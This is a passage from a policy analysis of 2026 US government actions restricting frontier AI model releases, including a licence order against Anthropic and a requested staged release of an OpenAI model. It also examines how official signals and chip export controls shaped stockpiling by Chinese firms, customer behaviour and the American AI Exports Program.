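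The draft order that went to Trump later that month was voluntary. He was due to sign it on 21 May, with leading AI executives invited to the Oval Office. He called off the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical text. The main change was that developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners, instead of up to 90.

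In Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), an outside expert blamed the "whiplash" on "fractures" within the administration. That would explain why Hassett's remark was such a bad forecast. When officials disagree, one who speaks on television may be giving only his own position, which the administration may not adopt.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, tells the security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, let officials examine it before release, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. Trump gave the agencies 60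 days to set this up.

He also included a disclaimer that nothing in the section on model releases should be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic the licence order.

Lutnick did not violate the order's text. The disclaimer means only that one section creates no new licensing power, and it does not forbid officials from using powers they already have. Another clause leaves untouched "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Commerce had, or at least claimed, such authority under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Anthropic could not have enforced the disclaimer in court anyway because, under its closing provision, the order gives nobody rights against the government.

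These closing clauses are standard in executive orders, but even specialist reporters took the disclaimer to be stronger than it is. Lennett wrote on the day Trump signed the order that it "explicitly forbids" compulsory licensing, and anyone who relied on that description would have been surprised by what happened on 12 June. In July, after the Anthropic order, Axios still wrote in *Scoop* (2026) that the executive order "bars" such licensing.

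### OpenAI's staged release

The day after the Anthropic order, The Information reported that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other AI companies. According to DigitalToday, a Korean news site that relayed the report, a US official said the order came because Anthropic had refused to fix weaknesses in its models. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they would avoid similar controls if they cooperated.

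OpenAI had been cooperating since before the order and had already shown the government what its next model, GPT-5.6, could do. Even so, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

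Axios' source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber". OpenAI's own tests support the comparison. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while writing about a third as much text. The model had not managed to carry out a complete attack on two web browsers by itself.

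That explanation doesn't fit easily with what officials said on 13 June, when they attributed the Anthropic order to the company's conduct, but the two can be reconciled. In these two cases, Washington seems to have decided whether to intervene based on the model's abilities, and whether to send a request or an order based on the developer's cooperation. The 13 June denial was accurate about orders, but it didn't warn that Washington might make requests.

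OpenAI began its limited release on 26 June. It described the first users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it merely sent officials a list. Bloomberg reported that the government approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). Also on 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Both companies were now releasing their strongest models only to users the government knew about, Anthropic under an export control order and OpenAI because officials had asked.

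Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" but the best way to a wide release, which he hoped would follow a couple of weeks later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation did further testing, with OpenAI's technical experts on hand in Washington, and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about when Altman had hoped.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right about the law, which did not require OpenAI to ask permission.

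But a release is fully voluntary only if the developer can refuse a request without being punished. Later in July, Kessler, the head of BIS, warned a House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for developers who ignored the June order, which suggested that refusing could have consequences. He and the White House official were both describing Trump's voluntary scheme, and a developer deciding whether to decline a request would have been unwise to listen only to the White House.

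*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 17 July 2026) reported that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. One anonymous source said that "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of these approvals. The White House repeated its denial. The June order tells the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, and leaves the selection of early users to the voluntary scheme. If CNBC's source was right, officials had gone beyond the order, but this was one person's account of a plan.

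Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized "recurring flip-flopping" over these weeks. Four days after the Anthropic order, Joseph Hoefer, the policy strategist outside the government, said it "could turn out to be a one-off", according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). By early December, Commerce had issued no similar order.

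### When another department writes the rule

Kessler also told the House committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on releases of leading models, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Neither remark indicated that in November BIS would publish a strict new rule on rented chips and remove model weights from the control list.

Kessler may have known little about that rule in July, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a small group in the administration had been working on it in recent weeks. The head of BIS is normally the best source on a new export control, but this time a company would have learned more from people close to the Treasury, whose head had spoken publicly about sanctions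 and the Entity List.

Warren's testimony the same month was even less informative. Her answers quoted in IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026) contain nothing as definite as the vow in the headline. She told the Senate Banking Committee that she would start from the statute, that she understood "strong controls" were already in place, and that officials had to keep up with changing technology. Senator Jack Reed asked about an alleged loophole, since closed, that had reportedly let Chinese-owned firms bring in advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD. She said she was "not aware of any such loophole" but promised to review the rules. Nominees have no power over policy yet, and they have good reason to avoid commitments in front of the senators who will vote on them.

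The August leaks were accurate about the rule's subject and target. Tom's Hardware reported that officials might show a draft to industry as soon as September. The administration issued the final text on 16 November (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)), so a company that acted on the first reports had about three months to prepare.

### Threats since October

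Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, where he handles relations with AI developers. In October The Information asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of technology. A White House official had already named export controls as one possible "stick".

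Michael's remarks are evidence of how some officials see the June order. He does not write export rules, though, and by Kessler's account Commerce does not need the Pentagon's agreement to send a company a letter like the one Anthropic received. Michael said Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. If so, the only real warning was a private request that Anthropic's customers had no way of hearing about.

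Michael also presented export controls as a way to make American companies cooperate, whereas Lutnick's letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence. A developer fighting a future order in court would probably quote Michael to argue that officials were using a national security law to discipline a company.

Hassett's latest statement, made to CNN on 29 November, was about chips. He said Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that relays Bloomberg's report. Outside researchers estimate that smugglers had already taken the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s there by the end of 2025. Whether Hassett's condition has been met therefore depends on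 which chips he meant and what officials will accept as confirmation. He also said, without any condition, that sales of next-generation chips would face more rigorous procedures.

The same day, Representative Michael McCaul predicted that a law on chip exports would have bipartisan support in the next Congress. Neither man is reported to have mentioned controls on models.

### How far can sixteen statements be trusted?

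The leaks about export rules have the best record. Reports of a draft or plan in September 2022, May 2024 and August 2026 were each followed by a rule on the same subject, one, eight and three months later respectively. But three successes prove little, because even if only 37% of such leaks came true, three out of three would do so about one time in twenty. The true rate may also be lower than the record suggests, because leaks that come to nothing are easily forgotten and hard to find years later. A president can also stop a finished draft on the day he is due to sign it, as happened with the executive order postponed in May 2026.

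The three denials, namely Trump's disclaimer, the assurance about other companies and the statement that no permission was needed, are closer to one case than to three, because they all date from the same five weeks of 2026 and concern the same dispute over who should get the strongest models. Each was accurate about the legal instrument it named but would have misled a company that wanted to know whether it could release its model freely.

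BIS promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it kept that promise in substance as well as in words. The promise concerned its own conduct, and BIS could carry it out alone. By contrast, the officials who spoke for the White House in June and July described what the law required and left out what other officials might ask for.

Leaks may predict public rules well but still fail to predict orders like Anthropic's. A rule usually passes through several agencies over weeks or months, and many people see it. But Commerce can write a letter to one company in an afternoon without formal review by other departments, so there may be no circulating draft to leak.

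However, letters are sometimes followed by rules. In 2022 Commerce based industry-wide restrictions on its letters to three equipment makers. It has not done the same with its letter to Anthropic, and the next time BIS changed the control list's coverage of AI models, it removed the only entry for model weights.

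## How do official signals change what companies, investors and foreign governments do?

Companies act on what they expect a government to do, so officials can change what companies buy and build by discussing a control, even if they never impose it. The clearest evidence comes from China, where companies bought chipmaking machines and AI chips ahead of several controls. The few available measurements show a much smaller shift away from American AI among foreign customers than many people predicted after the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

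### Why react before there is a rule?

A buyer that expects to lose a supplier has reason to order goods before it needs them. It can stockpile machines and chips, which last for years, but not a subscription to an AI model, because it can't collect next year's answers in advance. However, a laboratory that trains its own model on another model's answers could collect more of them before it loses access.

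A company that does not know what a rule will say may delay an investment until it does. It may also go ahead but avoid anything the rule might forbid. American suppliers in the New York Fed study did this when they dropped Chinese customers they could legally have kept.

Companies can also change what they sell. A chip designer can make a weaker chip, and an AI developer can release a model to fewer people, in the hope that officials will not restrict the product.

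Foreign customers have to consider whether Washington might cut off their access. A hospital in Lyon that builds its software around one American model could lose it overnight. The hospital can pay engineers to keep a second supplier ready, or download an open-weight model that no government can switch off.

### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a cloud company is planning a data centre in Malaysia when an official says that new limits on American chips there are possible. The company can build now or wait a year. If it builds now and a rule comes, it will have signed up the wrong customers and will lose money. If it waits, it will lose some business to competitors but can design the data centre to fit any rule. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars.

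| | No rule comes | A rule comes |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −100 |
| Wait a year | 60 | 30 |

If the company puts the chance of a rule at 30%, building now earns it 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = $40 million on average. Waiting earns 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = $51 million, so it waits. It would build now only if it thought the chance was below about 24%.

If no rule comes, the company earns $60 million instead of the $100 million it would have made without the warning. Suppose it could also have earned $60 million by building a data centre that complied with a clear rule published on the first day. The warning alone has then cost the company $40 million, as much as the rule would have. The company would even prefer the rule to a 30% chance of one, because $60 million is more than the $51 million it could expect to earn under that uncertainty.

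An accurate warning can still help. If the chance of a rule really is 30%, a company that heard no warning would build and earn $40 million on average, $11 million less than if it had waited. But a company that overestimates the chance may wait when it would earn more by building. If the chance is really 10%, waiting earns $57 million on average and building earns $80 million. Officials' public statements have done little to help companies judge these chances.

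### Did China stockpile chipmaking machines?

Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines in July 2023, the United States widened its own controls that November, and Dutch restrictions took full effect in January 2024. Chinese companies knew about all three in advance. Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools* describes record buying in the summer of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. Later figures come from TechNode (2023), Display Daily's *China Sees Jump in Semiconductor Equipment Imports Amid Latest US Export Controls*, The Edge Singapore and Bloomberg Law's *China Buys Near-Record $40 Billion of Chip Gear to Beat US Curbs* (2024).

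| Period | Chinese imports | Change on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2023 | $5 billion of chipmaking machines | Up 70% | Tom's Hardware |
| July–September 2023 | $8.75 billion of chipmaking machines | Up 93% | TechNode |
| October 2023 | $4.3 billion of chipmaking machines | Up nearly 80% | Display Daily |
| December 2023 | $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography machines | Up almost 1,000% | The Edge Singapore |
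| All of 2023 | Almost $40 billion of chipmaking machines | Up 14% | Bloomberg Law |

The monthly percentages make the rush look bigger than it was. Imports from July to October were about $6 billion higher than a year earlier, which is more than the increase for the whole year. Unless the sources define the machines differently, imports over the other eight months must have fallen, and some of the later buying made up for that. 2023 was not a record year either, since Quartz puts the 2021 total at more than $41 billion.

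The Dutch figures also depend on a small number of very expensive machines. TechNode reports that in November 2023, when the value of Dutch equipment imports rose tenfold, China imported 42 lithography machines from all countries. Only 16 came from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. Whether imports of Japanese machines rose in June 2023 depends on the comparison, since SCMP's *Tech war* reports that they were 41.6% higher than in May but 10.5% lower than a year before.

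ASML explains its Chinese sales differently, saying that other customers postponed deliveries, which let it fill older Chinese orders. China's share of the company's revenue rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm. In ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript*, published by Equibles, managers said that Chinese customers had placed most of that year's orders in 2022, and that ASML had met well under half of their demand over the previous two years.

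This explains the timing of the deliveries, but not why Chinese companies had ordered so much. Washington imposed its first big chip controls in October 2022, so some of those orders may already have been precautionary. ASML also has a commercial interest in denying stockpiling, because American lawmakers cite it to argue for tighter limits on the company's sales. Sterling and Vifflin (2025) report that in October 2025 ASML's finance chief ruled out stockpiling, saying the machines were in working factories. But a company that builds a factory early to get its machines before a control takes effect is also stockpiling, even if it has none in storage.

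China kept buying chipmaking machines after the controls took effect. Japan's exports to China rose 29% in January 2024, helped by demand for these machines, according to Fortune (2024). If Chinese companies had only brought their purchases forward, Japanese sales should have dropped. They were probably also building factories for older kinds of chip, using machines that the controls did not cover. Chinese companies did stockpile, but the trade figures do not show how much of the buying was stockpiling.

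### Chips ordered against a deadline

In early 2025 Chinese companies rushed to buy the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for about a million of them, roughly a year's supply, with delivery by the end of May if possible, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. One source valued these orders at more than $12 billion. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* puts first-quarter orders from all Chinese buyers at $16 billion or more. Nvidia had delivered only several billion dollars' worth of the rush orders when Washington imposed a licence requirement in April.

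Fortune (2025) relayed a different explanation that February, that companies wanted H20s to run DeepSeek's popular new models. Both explanations can be true. DeepSeek's success explains why companies wanted more chips, but not why they wanted a year's supply within months. The three companies had also begun preparing for a ban the previous year, before DeepSeek released R1.

Malaysia is a more doubtful case. It imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the kind of chip used for AI, in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped Malaysia's purchases from 15 May. If buyers were trying to beat that date, they were reacting to a rule that never applied to anyone. But Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, and smugglers were using it as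 a route to China, so imports might have risen sharply anyway.

### Obeying a rule that nobody enforces

In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations. Felice Laird, a former Commerce official who advises mostly smaller companies, told an industry committee the next month that she would not be comfortable telling a client to ignore the rule. "Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say*. She advised complying with the rules as published, noting that officials were promising bigger penalties and had considered extending the time they have to prosecute some violations.

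Laird's caution was reasonable, since the rule was arguably still law. But a company that took her advice would have complied for about seventeen months with a rule that BIS never enforced and then deleted.

The rule also offered licence exceptions, which added to the confusion. Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that officials had told some companies they could still use them. Other members were unsure whether the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 still applied. BIS had also warned that companies might break the law by taking "any action with respect to" certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend. Woolf said lawyers disagreed about what that covered, and that a company selling an ordinary product often cannot tell whether its customer uses such chips.

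In April 2025, several lawyers were already telling clients to be careful about any deal that future controls on China might affect, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy*. Peter Jeydel of the law firm Troutman Pepper blamed "a lack of predictability".

All of this evidence consists of statements by advisers. Some of them earn money from complicated rules, and Woolf's members would like looser ones. Nobody has published a count of the deals that companies delayed or dropped because of the uncertainty, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for stockpiling.

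### Products built to satisfy officials

Nvidia's H20 shows the risk of designing a product to fit the current rules, because officials can change them. Nvidia gave up a great deal of performance to keep the chip below the export limits. One analyst put its performance about 75% below that of the H100 family, according to IEEE ComSoc's *U.S. export controls on Nvidia H20 AI chips* (2025). On 14 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence, and the company announced a $5.5 billion charge.

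AI developers have changed how they release models rather than how they design them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release soon after the order to Anthropic, but it was already cooperating before the order, which may therefore have made less difference than the timing suggests.

Fable 5 was less convenient when Anthropic brought it back in July. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on the suspension, reports that some programming work went to the older Opus 4.8 instead, that the model had a weekly usage limit, and that it would soon cost extra. The new safety filter explains the switch to Opus 4.8. The order probably does not explain the extra charge, because Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* reports that Anthropic had planned from the start to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks.

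### What people predicted after the June order

Investors and analysts expected the order to hurt American AI companies. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios that customers would now worry about future models from OpenAI and Google too, and that export controls always encourage other suppliers. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring, expected Washington to keep controlling access to leading models.

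Foreign politicians drew similar conclusions. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying it was "never a good idea to have one option". According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a wake-up call, and the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals testing the model had lost access to it. The European Union's plan for "tech sovereignty" and Canada's national AI strategy both came out before the order, so it cannot have caused them, but it gave their supporters a good example.

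Some of the strongest statements came from companies that stood to gain. China's Z.AI said that nobody should be able to withdraw "frontier intelligence". The founder of Upstage, a Korean AI company, called for Korea to become as self-reliant as possible. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Japan suggested it might use OpenAI's models to strengthen its cyber defences. Using OpenAI's models would protect Japan against another order to Anthropic, but not against wider US controls.

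Japan's choice reflects how few alternatives there are. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind leading models, and that the cost of training the best ones at least doubles every year. They advise other countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their own borders, share resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

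Open models were a poor substitute in cybersecurity that summer. British and American government testers tried Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so about twenty times on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them.

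### What people measured

Z.AI's shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order. But the company had just released a new model, GLM-5.2, so the rise does not show how much investors cared about the order.

OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of models, provides better data. *Quantitative Analysis* divides OpenRouter's traffic by developer. The order came on 12 June. The table combines some of the smaller rows.

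| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.AI | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The post's figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that Z.AI took Anthropic's share. Anthropic lost about three percentage points, but the four other Chinese developers lost more than eight, and the five Chinese companies together had a slightly smaller share at the end of June than in the week of the order. Many of Z.AI's new users may have left other Chinese models for a better one. Z.AI also cannot have started from zero, because the post records about 63 billion tokens a day for the company's older model, or nearly 2% of the traffic.

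Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% between the week of the order and the end of June, and was still roughly a fifth higher than before it released Fable 5. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter before the order, largely because they are cheap. In August, Fortune (2026) put the price of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at about a twelfth of GPT-5.5's. Lower prices gave customers a good reason to try Chinese models whether or not they feared another order.

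Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 individual developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Hua tracked their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) and used the labels that Anthropic's coding tool adds to identify which model had helped with each one.

In the three days Fable 5 was available before the suspension, it appeared on 82.3% of these developers' labelled requests. During the suspension, 74.6% were labelled Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. After Fable 5 returned, its share was only 26.9%. The drop is not clear evidence of a lasting loss, because Hua chose developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days, so the first figure was bound to be high. The new filter and the extra cost could also have put them off. The labels cover only Anthropic's models, so they cannot be used to count the programmers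 who started using a competitor's.

Losing Fable 5 seems to have done these developers little harm. When they had the model, their projects accepted 1.4 percentage points more of their requests within a week, a difference that could easily be chance. The measure is crude, since developers approved nearly all of their own requests, and it leaves out security teams, who had more use for the model's special abilities. Still, the result suggests that many customers could replace a suspended American model with the next-best American model with little loss, which would explain why they did not rush to leave.

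### Selling American AI while restricting it

The June order also strained the government's own sales campaign. In July 2025 President Trump created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. The government promotes the chosen packages abroad, reviews their export licences faster and gives them priority for federal finance.

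The programme had problems before June. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and confusion in March. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned the day before the Anthropic order that the programme might only approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

After the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers". An unnamed industry source expected foreign customers to hesitate before committing to American AI. The White House said it was balancing innovation and national security.

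Commerce had received 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June, the same day it withdrew the order, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). David Fogel, the Commerce official in charge, told Congress this was probably three times what his staff had expected (IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)). The order clearly did not deter American companies, but they had been preparing since April, and applying committed them to very little in return for possible government help. Ball and the industry source were worried about foreign buyers, whose reaction the number of applications does not measure.

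Commerce chose 33 groups on 16 November, the same day it issued the rule on rented chips. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that from 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal, without offering a full package. Being chosen brings government support but no contract (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). Signed foreign contracts would be a better test of the damage, but it is too early to count them.

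### Should officials give warning?

The main argument for silence is that a warning gives rivals time to stock up. The time they need depends on the product. A chipmaking machine takes six months to a year to arrive, according to TechNode, so a month's notice mostly speeds up delivery of existing orders, while a year's notice lets buyers place new ones. Governments can also limit stockpiling privately, as when ASML cancelled some shipments to China at Washington's request a few weeks before the Dutch controls began, according to The Edge Singapore. For open weights, any notice would defeat the purpose of the control, because people could download the file the same day.

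Supporters of warnings can reply that silence prevents officials from finding mistakes in a rule before it takes effect. In 2007 BIS narrowed a planned control on exports to China after public comments. But in March 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, urged his staff to limit conversations with exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily. Jeannette Chu of the National Foreign Trade Council, which represents exporters, said companies' advice had helped prevent rules that would have harmed national security. She has an interest in more consultation, but BIS can hardly know every use of a chip or machine without asking the people who sell it.

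Warnings can also lead other governments to act. According to Fulcrum, Bloomberg reported on 5 July 2025 that Commerce planned to require licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. Nine days later, Malaysia imposed its own controls on sending such chips onward, according to Baker McKenzie. Washington did not issue its licence requirement for another sixteen months. Malaysia's decision cannot be attributed entirely to the Bloomberg report, because in March Fortune (2025) had already described American concern about chips passing through Malaysia, and Malaysia may have been drafting its controls for some time.

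Keeping a coming restriction secret helps least when it covers access to a model over the internet. Foreign customers cannot stockpile access, and the developer can watch for unusually heavy use during a notice period. A few days' warning in June would have let hospitals and security teams switch models in an orderly way. It would also have given attackers a few more days to use the reported bypass, so the decision to give warning should have depended on how dangerous the bypass was.

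Officials can avoid some of the trade-off by publishing a finished rule that applies immediately to new business and later to existing business. BIS did this in November 2026, though press leaks in August had already given Chinese companies three months to react.

### How could researchers separate a signal from a rule?

Trade totals mix several causes, but narrower comparisons could separate them. Researchers could compare sales of chipmaking machines that a coming control would cover with sales of similar machines that it would not. A general expansion of Chinese factories would raise sales of both, while stockpiling would mainly raise sales of the covered machines and leave a dip after the control began. Order dates would be more useful than delivery dates, because manufacturers may take a year to fill an order.

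The AI Diffusion Rule is an unusually good test of whether an expected rule changes behaviour, because companies prepared for it but never had to follow it. It would have capped chip sales to Malaysia and left sales to Japan almost unrestricted. If Malaysia's imports rose faster than Japan's before 15 May 2025 and fell back after BIS abandoned the rule, the expected cap probably caused some of the buying. The August 2026 leaks allow a similar test. If chip shipments to Southeast Asia jumped between August and mid-November and then dropped, that would suggest companies were buying ahead of the rule on rented chips.

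For the June order, the best comparison is between Anthropic's American and foreign customers. Both groups lost Fable 5 on the same day and got it back with the same filter and prices. But foreign customers have more reason to fear another order, especially now that Anthropic can ask its users for their nationality. If they were slower to return than Americans doing similar work, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much the signal deterred them.
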